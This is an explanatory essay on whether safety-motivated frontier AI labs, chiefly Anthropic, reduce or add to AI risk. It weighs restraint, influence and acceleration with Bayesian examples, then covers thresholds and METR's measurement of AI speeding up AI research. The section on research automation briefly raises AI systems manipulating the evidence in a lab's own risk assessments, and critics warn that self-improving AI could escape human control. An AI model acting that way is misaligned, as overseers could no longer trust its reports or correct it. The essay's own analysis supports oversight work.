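# Observations that would settle whether safety-motivated frontier AI labs were a good idea

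## What are safety-motivated labs, and what is the dispute about them?

A safety-motivated lab is a company that builds frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and gives reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for doing so. The definition covers any such lab whose founders give this reason, even if they are insincere or the reason is a bad one. At least four companies have met this definition at some point, two of them more clearly in their early years than today.

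Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer the next year that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Altman had written earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk in particular feared leaving the field to Google. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful and well-intentioned project that came close to building human-level AI first.

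Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left to start Anthropic in 2021 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'*). Several colleagues left with him. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, so that product deadlines would not put pressure on the safety work.

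The founders of the later labs had mostly worked at the earlier ones or worried about them. Supporters see these founders as acting on their principles, while critics see each new lab as one more company in the race. Most of the argument now concerns Anthropic, which claims most insistently to be motivated by safety. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic is currently winning.

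### Why the frontier is expensive

To train a model, engineers run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the system predicts its training data well. In the mid-2010s some of the people who later founded Anthropic noticed that larger systems were consistently better. Computation in the largest training runs was then growing tenfold a year, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In 2019 members of the group developed what they called scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as its makers add computation, data and size. Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published a version in January 2020 in which a model's prediction error shrinks in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used, if it is used efficiently. Ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11 percent. The gain is small,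 but engineers can predict it before training, and modest drops in error have accompanied large jumps in what models can do.

So progress in the field depends on large, planned investments. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If the leaders' computation grows tenfold in a year, a lab that starts level with them but keeps its computing budget flat ends the year with a tenth of theirs. If growth is slower, the lab falls behind more gradually. To stay at the frontier, a lab has to find more money every year from investors or customers. Both will want something in return, and much of the dispute is about what they get.

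### The case for building

Anthropic published its reasons in March 2023, and Amodei (2026) restated them in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The argument starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one careful company builds it. In 2023 Anthropic based this premise on the scaling trend and on how much more could still be spent, since training a leading model cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. By September 2026 the argument was also political. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The benefits are an important part of the argument for Amodei, who trained as a biologist and came to AI hoping to speed up medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few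 years later.

If the technology is coming, the open question is how people build it. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. The developers' ability to keep control of the model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they will withhold it when something looks wrong.

Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3, which they describe as "arguably the first modern 'large' language model". Having spent several years building this technology makes them harder to believe when they say it is coming anyway. A defender can answer that other companies had the chips, the money and the same trend lines, and would have got there a little later. The two sides disagree about how much later.

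The next step in the argument is that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic gave several reasons in 2023. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles and AI feedback replaces some of the human feedback. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only someone who has them can show it convincingly. Anthropic acknowledged that this "forces us to confront a difficult trade-off", since the research could hasten the dangers it studies. As precautions, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and it kept the first version of its model Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research. It released a Claude to the public once the gap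 to other companies' models had narrowed.

Amodei has since made this step harder to defend for the early years. In September 2026, explaining why a pause would have made little sense in 2023, he compared studying the alignment risks of that period's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. (Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend.) He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, the safety research that a frontier lab could do in 2023 was less valuable than Anthropic then suggested. Those years mainly gave Anthropic a place at the frontier in 2026, when the research became productive. That can still justify them, provided nobody could have joined late and the lab now uses its position for safety.

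The last step is that one lab's good safety practices push its rivals to adopt them, which Anthropic calls the race to the top. Amodei insists that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He says that other companies can copy a safety technique once it is public, that detailed risk reports improve public oversight, and that responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals who want those people have to match the practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in it. He names neither the companies nor the practices, so outsiders cannot check the story, but the mechanism is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employer.

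Commercial success also gets a company a hearing from lawmakers, and Amodei now uses that access to propose a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed. Some critics concede part of this. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) thinks the company's strategy is deeply flawed but acknowledges that commercial success is extremely useful for policy influence and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

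Put together, the steps yield a claim about two worlds. A company run this way, Amodei writes, could leave the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without the company. He then names the main difficulty himself. The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, because it can pull harder on the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In 2023 Anthropic had written that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in capabilities. By November 2026 its chief executive was treating the lead as a source of influence, with acceleration as its price. (He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully.)

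Amodei defends the tradeoff by saying that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports examples from his October defence, including holding back a model called Mythos for four months and turning away firms controlled by the People's Republic of China. Each of these meant giving something up, but the evidence comes from Amodei himself, whose decisions it supports, and it cannot show how fast other labs would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

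The case also includes a demanding standard that Anthropic set itself for when to stop building AI. In 2023 the company sorted the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, according to how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they can prevent the development of dangerous AI. Because such a world might look fine until very late, the company wrote that it should always act as though it may be in one until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. Amodei has likewise said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI cannot be built safely.

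### The case against

The acceleration objection is that such a lab speeds up AI development and so adds more risk than it removes. This could be true even if the lab's leaders are sincere. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but still concludes that the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton blames the incentives. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. On this view, a careful entrant adds to the competitive pressure on the others and soon comes under the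 same pressure.

Safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as a safety technique and also made chatbots worth paying for. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field argue over whether this "really" was safety research, but maintained that it was, because later safety methods built on it. The technique could be both safety research and a commercial advance, in which case some of a lab's safety work is also part of its contribution to the race.

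Critics gave these complaints their most prominent form on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* make these charges:

- Anthropic warns that AI which improves itself "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first".
- It "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".
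- It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
- It has "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

Some critics conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI in turn.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports specific criticisms from the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organised the statement. The center said that Anthropic warns about RSI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also said that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. The word "quietly"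 is the least convincing part of the criticism, since CNN covered the February change that same month. The change itself matters more, because a promise to pause constrains a company only when pausing would hurt it, and Anthropic removed the promise before it faced that situation.

The statement's preamble describes all the companies as racing toward superintelligence, but singles out Anthropic on the grounds that it alone sells itself as the safety company. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme technological risks, goes further. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement. His charge is harder to support than the preamble's, because it requires comparing Anthropic with companies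 that disclose less, not just showing that Anthropic's conduct falls short of its reputation.

More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories hold opposing views on AI. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fears that AI will cause human extinction, while Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three Fields medallists, the heads of several PauseAI groups and a former prime minister of Nepal also signed. Some signatories run their own AI companies, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI.

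This list is good evidence that Anthropic's safety reputation is contested well beyond one camp, but poor evidence about whether the world would be safer without the company. Verdon presumably does not mind that Anthropic speeds up AI development, so his name does not support the acceleration objection. Such people can still share a distrust of a company that, in the words of the Center's director Dan Hendrycks, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

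Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, wrote an open letter on October 8, 2026 to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. The letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), asks them to quit. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He argues that shareholders, profit and fear of rivals constrain the chief executives, and he does not expect sufficient regulation in time. He rejects the argument that America must reach RSI before China, along with each company's belief that it must get there before the others. He also admits that he once believed what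 he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he invites readers to check whether they are doing the same.

One objection is that if careful researchers leave the frontier labs, careless ones will train the models. Bengio answers that the careful ones have somewhere better to go, such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He and Amodei are therefore both recruiting safety-minded researchers, and they agree that these researchers are scarce and that their choices influence companies. They disagree about whether those researchers should reward the most careful frontier lab or withdraw from all of them, as Bengio wants.

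### Three claims that can come apart

Supporters and critics often fail to address each other's arguments because they compare Anthropic with different things. Amodei compares the world with Anthropic to the world without it, while Bengio considers what the same people could achieve elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), compares the company with what the situation requires, and observes that a company can be better than every alternative and still "insufficient to meet the moment". For him the verdict depends largely on how hard alignment is. Anthropic looks good if competence and real concern for safety are enough to solve it, but if it is much harder than that, things look grim for everyone. Evidence about a company's conduct cannot settle how hard alignment is, but it can bear on three narrower claims.

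The *restraint claim* is that a safety-motivated lab will hold back when safety requires it and doing so means a sacrifice. A delay is weak evidence of a lab's character if the lab gives up nothing, and it protects nobody if the model is harmless, even if the sacrifice is large.

The *influence claim* is that such a lab makes rivals and governments act more safely than they otherwise would. This claim could hold even if the lab gave in to pressure, since rivals might keep a practice that the lab had introduced and then dropped.

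Critics who make the *acceleration objection* need evidence for it, just as supporters need evidence for their claims. They have to show that the lab made AI arrive sooner, and that the lost time reduced safety more than the lab's restraint and influence improved it.

By Amodei's comparison, a safety-motivated lab was a good idea if its restraint and influence together remove more risk than its acceleration adds. All three effects depend on how close the lab is to the frontier. A lab far behind does little harm by speeding things up, but its restraint protects almost no one and few rivals will copy it. As a lab moves closer to the front, all three effects can grow, which is why Amodei's admission about the lead matters so much. CA23 interprets Anthropic's conduct as a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It estimates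 that the lead would last less than a month. If that estimate is right, even a lab that fully intends to hold back would have very little time to do so.

Different tests bear on different ones of these claims. What a lab does at a dangerous capability threshold, or under pressure from shareholders, bears mostly on restraint. If a rival moves ahead, the lab's response tests its restraint and shows whether it speeds up. A proposed law that would bind the lab tests both its restraint and its influence on governments. Whether rivals copy its safety practices bears on influence, and the pace of the whole field bears on acceleration. One event can support both sides of the dispute. A lab that releases a stronger model after months of safety testing has shown some restraint, but it has also given its rivals a higher level of performance to beat.

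## What makes an observation able to change the verdict?

An event should change someone's view of a lab only to the extent that one side of the dispute would have expected it more than the other. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Call the two rival hypotheses A and B, and the new evidence E. Then:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities someone assigns to each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(A) / P(B) is the *prior odds*. The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if A is true. P(E | A) / P(E | B) is the *likelihood ratio*. The left side is the *posterior odds*, the ratio of A's probability to B's after seeing the evidence. If A and B are the only possibilities, odds of O correspond to a probability of O / (1 + O) for A, a formula given in Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem*.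 For example, odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of two thirds.

"Likelihood" refers to how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, which is different from how probable the hypothesis is. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the term a regrettable choice. "A sincere lab would publish a risk report" is a claim about P(E | A). On its own, it gives no reason to believe the lab is sincere, because an insincere lab might publish one just as often. A *diagnostic observation* is one whose likelihood ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

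### An illustrative example

Let A be the hypothesis that a lab accepts real losses to restrain itself, and B the hypothesis that safety is mainly a brand. Suppose someone initially considers A and B equally likely. The probabilities that follow only illustrate the method, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose the lab delays a model by a few weeks. (*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a real delay of about this size.) Perhaps this has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.3 under B, since a brand also gains from looking careful. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds go from 1 to 2 and belief in A rises from 50% to 67%. A year-long halt is much less likely under either hypothesis, say 0.2 under A and 0.01 under B, but its likelihood ratio is 20, so it would raise belief in A from 50% to 95%. If the year-long halt never comes, the ratio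 is 0.8 / 0.99, or about 0.81, and belief in A falls only to 45%.

| Observation | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio | Belief in A, starting from 50% | Belief in A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| Year-long halt | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| No year-long halt | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 45% | 8% |

A rare sacrifice, such as halting for a year, is very informative when it happens, but its absence is barely informative, because even a lab of type A would usually not halt for that long. A critic who points out that a lab has never done so has a real argument, but on these numbers it should shift our estimate by only five percentage points. The last column shows that a skeptic would remain a skeptic after the short delay but become a hesitant believer after the long halt.

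The absence of an act is stronger evidence when the situation called for it. Suppose a lab's own tests show that a model is dangerous and that its safeguards fail. A type A lab might then halt with probability 0.8 and a type B lab with probability 0.05. If the lab carries on, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.95, and the probability that it is type A drops from 50% to 17%. So a lab's behaviour at a capability threshold, or under a law that would bind it, can be stronger evidence than years of its behaviour when neither applies.

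### Evidence with a common cause

Small pieces of evidence can look strong together when their ratios are multiplied. Suppose a lab delays a model, publishes a long risk report and endorses a safety bill, and each act has a ratio of 2. The product is 8, which would raise belief in A from 50% to 89%.

But suppose the lab did all of this in the months before it sold shares, when a reputation for care was worth most to it. Once its managers had decided to look careful, we would expect the report and the endorsement even if safety were only a brand. The correct ratio for the second event, E2, is P(E2 | A, E1) / P(E2 | B, E1), which accounts for what we already learned from the first event, E1. Here that ratio may be close to 1, and so may the ratio for the third event. If both are, belief in A should stay near 67%.

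Critics can overcount in the same way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Benton had left the company two weeks before writing about it. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, but Coxon's resignation that week prompted him to say more immediately. Their decisions to leave were separate, but the timing of their public warnings partly shares a cause.

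### Why sincerity does not settle the matter

Hypothesis A concerns only the restraint claim. The verdict people want is whether the lab lowers total risk, and even a sincere lab may raise it.

To continue the example, suppose that a type A lab lowers total risk with probability 0.6, and a type B lab with probability 0.3. If the lab is equally likely to be either type, the probability that it lowers risk is 45%. The short delay raises this to 50%, and the year-long halt to 59%. Complete certainty that the lab is sincere would raise it only to 60%. An observer who saw a lab give up a year of revenue could therefore be almost sure of its good faith and still be nearly undecided about whether the company should exist. To get further, the observer would need evidence about the 0.6 itself, which depends on whether rivals copy the lab and how much the lab speeds up the field.

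(The calculation uses the halt only as evidence of character. A real halt would also change the risk directly, by an amount that depends on what rivals did next.)

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argues that too many AI developers do not believe in the risks or do not want to slow down (80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, October 2025). He expects that if Anthropic slowed down, those rivals would be delighted at their better chance of winning. If he is right, a halt would be strong evidence of sincerity but would do little for safety.

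When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, he granted that the company's leaders and staff had good intentions but still thought it had "a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in" human extinction or disempowerment (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*). He thinks the company is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. His doubts are mostly about how a well-meaning company and the AI race affect each other, so further evidence of good intentions would not remove them.

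### Four marks of a good test

A good test costs the lab something, separates the two sides, is visible to outsiders, and has criteria that someone fixed in advance.

Scholars of international relations have thought about cost for a long time, because governments also need to tell sincere promises from cheap ones. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, applied their work to AI in an October 2023 report. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, in politics, reputation or money, if it fails to make good on them. The report distinguishes four kinds:

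- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break.
- *Sunk costs* are part of the price from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due later, as with a promise of continuing verification.
- *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can win them back over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

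A promise to pause is easy to make, but it constrains a company later, when the company must either pause or lose trust by withdrawing the promise. Anthropic chose the loss of trust when it removed its pause commitments in February 2026. If that loss turns out to be small, the promise never constrained Anthropic very much. Carlsmith, writing when he was about to join Anthropic, is wary of any argument for the company that relies on its doing good things at a crippling commercial cost.

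Outsiders can also misjudge how much a lab gives up by acting. A delay may look like a large sacrifice when the lab gives up little, because the chips for the next training run have not arrived. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) defines *fakeability* as the ease with which someone can send a signal without performing the act it stands for. Coxon's resignation is hard to fake in this sense. He left two months before his equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone inventing the danger to raise the share price would have waited for the shares. The resignation shows what Coxon believes, but it is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic will do.

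An expensive action by a lab can't change the verdict if a purely commercial company would have done the same. For example, any company with models worth stealing would spend heavily to protect them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers people who read the labs' warnings as hype, distraction or a bid for favourable regulation. He points out that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A marketing plot would explain neither fact, so this is a strong reply to the hype theory. It has almost no bearing on whether the labs will show restraint, because a person can sincerely fear AI for years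 and then build it as fast as possible.

Visibility is often the hardest requirement to meet. The best evidence of restraint might be a model that a lab decided not to train, which outsiders would hear about only from the lab. CSET notes that openness meant as a signal can conflict with privacy and security. A company can cite those concerns to explain its silence whether or not they are the real reasons.

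Criteria fixed in advance, such as forecasts with dates and scores, prevent people from deciding what an event means after they have seen it, and avoid disputes over who predicted it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) includes a remark that shows how hard such criteria are to set. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. He asks anyone checking his cynicism to "tally only how things *end up*", and to ignore promises that nobody has yet had to keep. This is a sensible guard against promises that are easy to make, but it sets no date for the tally. One commenter wanted to give Yudkowsky credit for having called Anthropic's policy empty, but could not find where he had said so beforehand, and suspected "a retrodiction masquerading as a prediction". The commenter offered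 to retract this in return for a single link.

### Why both sides find confirmation

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release publicly. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* gives the favourable account, that Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible because the model was so good at attacking computer systems, and gave selected partners access so that defenders could get ahead. Two days after the report, TechCrunch's *Is Anthropic limiting the release of Mythos to protect the internet* raised the possibility that the security concerns were "a cover for a bigger problem" at the company. When Anthropic later released another model, Fable, cynics could ask why it had done so if Mythos was so dangerous. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, finds the company's actions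 understandable but its justifications for them unusual, and those justifications encourage both cynics and admirers.

Two people can reason correctly about such an event and end up disagreeing more than before. Suppose an admirer thinks that a lab of type A would withhold the model with probability 0.9, and a lab of type B with probability 0.3. A cynic who thinks that scarcity sells might say 0.6 and 0.9. If both start out 50% confident that the lab is type A, seeing it withhold the model moves the admirer to 75% and the cynic to 40%. They disagree about how a brand-driven company behaves, and they can use evidence from other companies to argue about that.

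People go wrong when they choose the probabilities after seeing what a lab did. The probabilities of withholding a model and of releasing it add up to 1, so if withholding counts against a lab, releasing must count in its favour. A cynic breaks this rule by calling the withholding a publicity stunt when they would have called a release reckless, and an admirer breaks it by crediting a delay to conscience and a launch to confidence in the safeguards.

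Introspection is a poor defence against motivated reasoning. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee with equity in the company wrote that the equity's value hardly affected their judgment, and a reader replied that not thinking about money is weak evidence that it has no influence. The reader is right, since a biased person and an unbiased one would probably give the same report. Bengio, looking back on his own motivated reasoning, recalls assuming that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, until the release of ChatGPT made the conflict unbearable.

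### What people said would change their minds

Few people in this dispute have named such evidence beforehand, and most of those who have were writing about Anthropic.

Karnofsky came closest to a public stopping rule in the 80,000 Hours interview. One of the readers who asked Carlsmith what would justify Anthropic's dropping out of the race quoted Karnofsky's answer to a similar question. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky declined to name a capability threshold. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and he saw concrete signs that it wanted to. If he only suspected both, he would ask whether governments and rivals would take a pause seriously or laugh and continue. This is a reasonable way to make the decision, but it gives outsiders a poor test, because they may never see the signs and a lab that carries on can always say that a pause would have achieved nothing.

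Carlsmith's case for Anthropic rests on useful things that a frontier lab is well placed to do, such as sharing evidence of frightening behaviour in models, supporting the right regulation and pauses, and turning to automated safety research at the right time. If Anthropic failed to do these things, his argument would fail too, but he gives no dates or quantities for them. He does say that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write publicly as he wishes.

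Another Anthropic employee wrote down events that would lead him to quit, some before he joined and others later. They include a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of financially disinterested trustees with power to elect directors, without a good replacement. When the third version of the policy gave up the promise to pause, critics asked whether that was such a violation. He replied that changing a policy is different from violating it, and that he thought the new version was better. But many people had understood the promise as "we will not do this", without "unless we change our minds in public", so a criterion that had looked firm did not settle whether the first hard case was a violation.

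His reply gave a more precise list, including knowingly misleading statements in a risk report, retaliation against someone who reports a breach, and going ahead without the approval of both the board and the trust when the justification is that a model adds little extra risk. These are much better criteria, though the public would probably learn of such events only from a leak or a whistleblower.

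One outside critic of Anthropic's trust would be partly reassured by two changes that are easier to see. The trust would hire full-time staff independent of the company, and a publicly named safety researcher without equity would report directly to it. Both changes would cost Anthropic very little, so they would reveal little about whether it will give up revenue for safety, but they would show whether its leaders will accept a supervisor with its own sources of information.

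## How can anyone tell that AI has begun to speed up AI research?

Many people now treat a lab reaching the research-automation threshold as the decisive test. Anthropic sets this threshold at AI that can replace the company's researchers or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Most dangerous capabilities add one danger each, but AI that speeds up AI research makes all the others arrive sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the other threats could then "develop very quickly".

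Oversight may not speed up as much as AI research does. Outside reviews and new laws take months of human work, and the models would change more in those months than they used to. AI systems might also do much of the research behind a lab's own risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers at this stage consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

A lead also matters more once AI has begun to speed up AI research. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before, and a lab that pauses for a month gives up two months of progress at the old pace. If better AI then speeds up research further, the gap between the leader and the other labs widens by itself. A lab therefore has the most to lose by holding back at this stage, which is also when critics most expect it to carry on. But the test only works if someone can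 tell when a lab has reached this stage.

### Two routes to the threshold

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. A lab can reach the threshold by either of two routes. On the first, its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. On the second, AI progress accelerates dramatically, and three conditions hold:

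- Anthropic observes or expects twice the usual rate of progress. The usual rate is both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

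The first condition contains a number, but the second requires only plausibility. The words "or expects" also let Anthropic declare the threshold met based on a forecast. That is sensible for a warning, which should come early, but it makes the threshold hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic has also adjusted the definition over time. It clarified the wording about doubling in April 2026 after readers found it unclear, and its August risk report lists an updated threshold among the changes to the policy.

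Other companies use different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) has two. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this lasts for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) has one level for AI that has sped up progress substantially beyond historical rates, with no figure for how much faster. Another level covers AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost.

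A doubled pace would cross Anthropic's threshold and arguably Google's first one, but fall well short of OpenAI's five-fold criterion for "Critical". The first company to report crossing its threshold may simply have the lowest one.

### Why doubled progress takes more than doubled researchers

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. In the policy's example, a lab ordinarily triples its computation in a year and also finds algorithms that get three times as much out of the same computation, which makes a ninefold gain in "effective compute". Because these gains compound, a lab at double the rate makes an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

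Suppose the lab's computation still only triples. Then better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three ordinary years of algorithmic discovery. To discover algorithms, researchers need time to think of ideas and chips to test them on. A simple economic model combines the two:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ L^a × K^(1 − a)

Here L is research labour, K is the computation available for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labour matters. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes labour and computation matter about equally, so a is one half. If K stays the same and researchers work twice as fast, the pace of discovery is multiplied by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. To triple the pace, they would have to work nine times as fast.

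| | Researchers' speed | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from computation | Combined gain | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1× | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1× |
| Researchers twice as fast | 2× | 4.7× | 3× | 14× | 1.2× |
| Anthropic's threshold | 9× | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2× |

On these assumptions, a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be far below the threshold. Anthropic likewise notes in the policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

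Cotra, who works at METR, calculates a speedup of four to nine times for the researchers under a range of assumptions. She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. She guesses that the speedup at Anthropic would by now have to be about tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but Cotra says her guess is very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

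### METR's estimate

To measure the pace of progress, METR needed a common scale for models released years apart. A single benchmark won't do, because early models all score near zero on a hard one and later models all score near 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks by fitting one equation to all their results:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

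C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best fit the known scores, then rescales the fitted capability for convenience to get the index. The pace of progress is the number of index points the best models gain per year.

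Because of the S-shape, such measurements get worse as models improve. When α_b × (C_m − D_b) rises from 0 to 1, the score goes from 50% to 73%, which is easy to see. When it rises from 4 to 5, the score goes from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few faulty questions can hide the difference. Also, a doubled slope means doubled progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

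The best outside evidence about Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models and included employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

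METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. These estimates are overall judgments based partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The main public number comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

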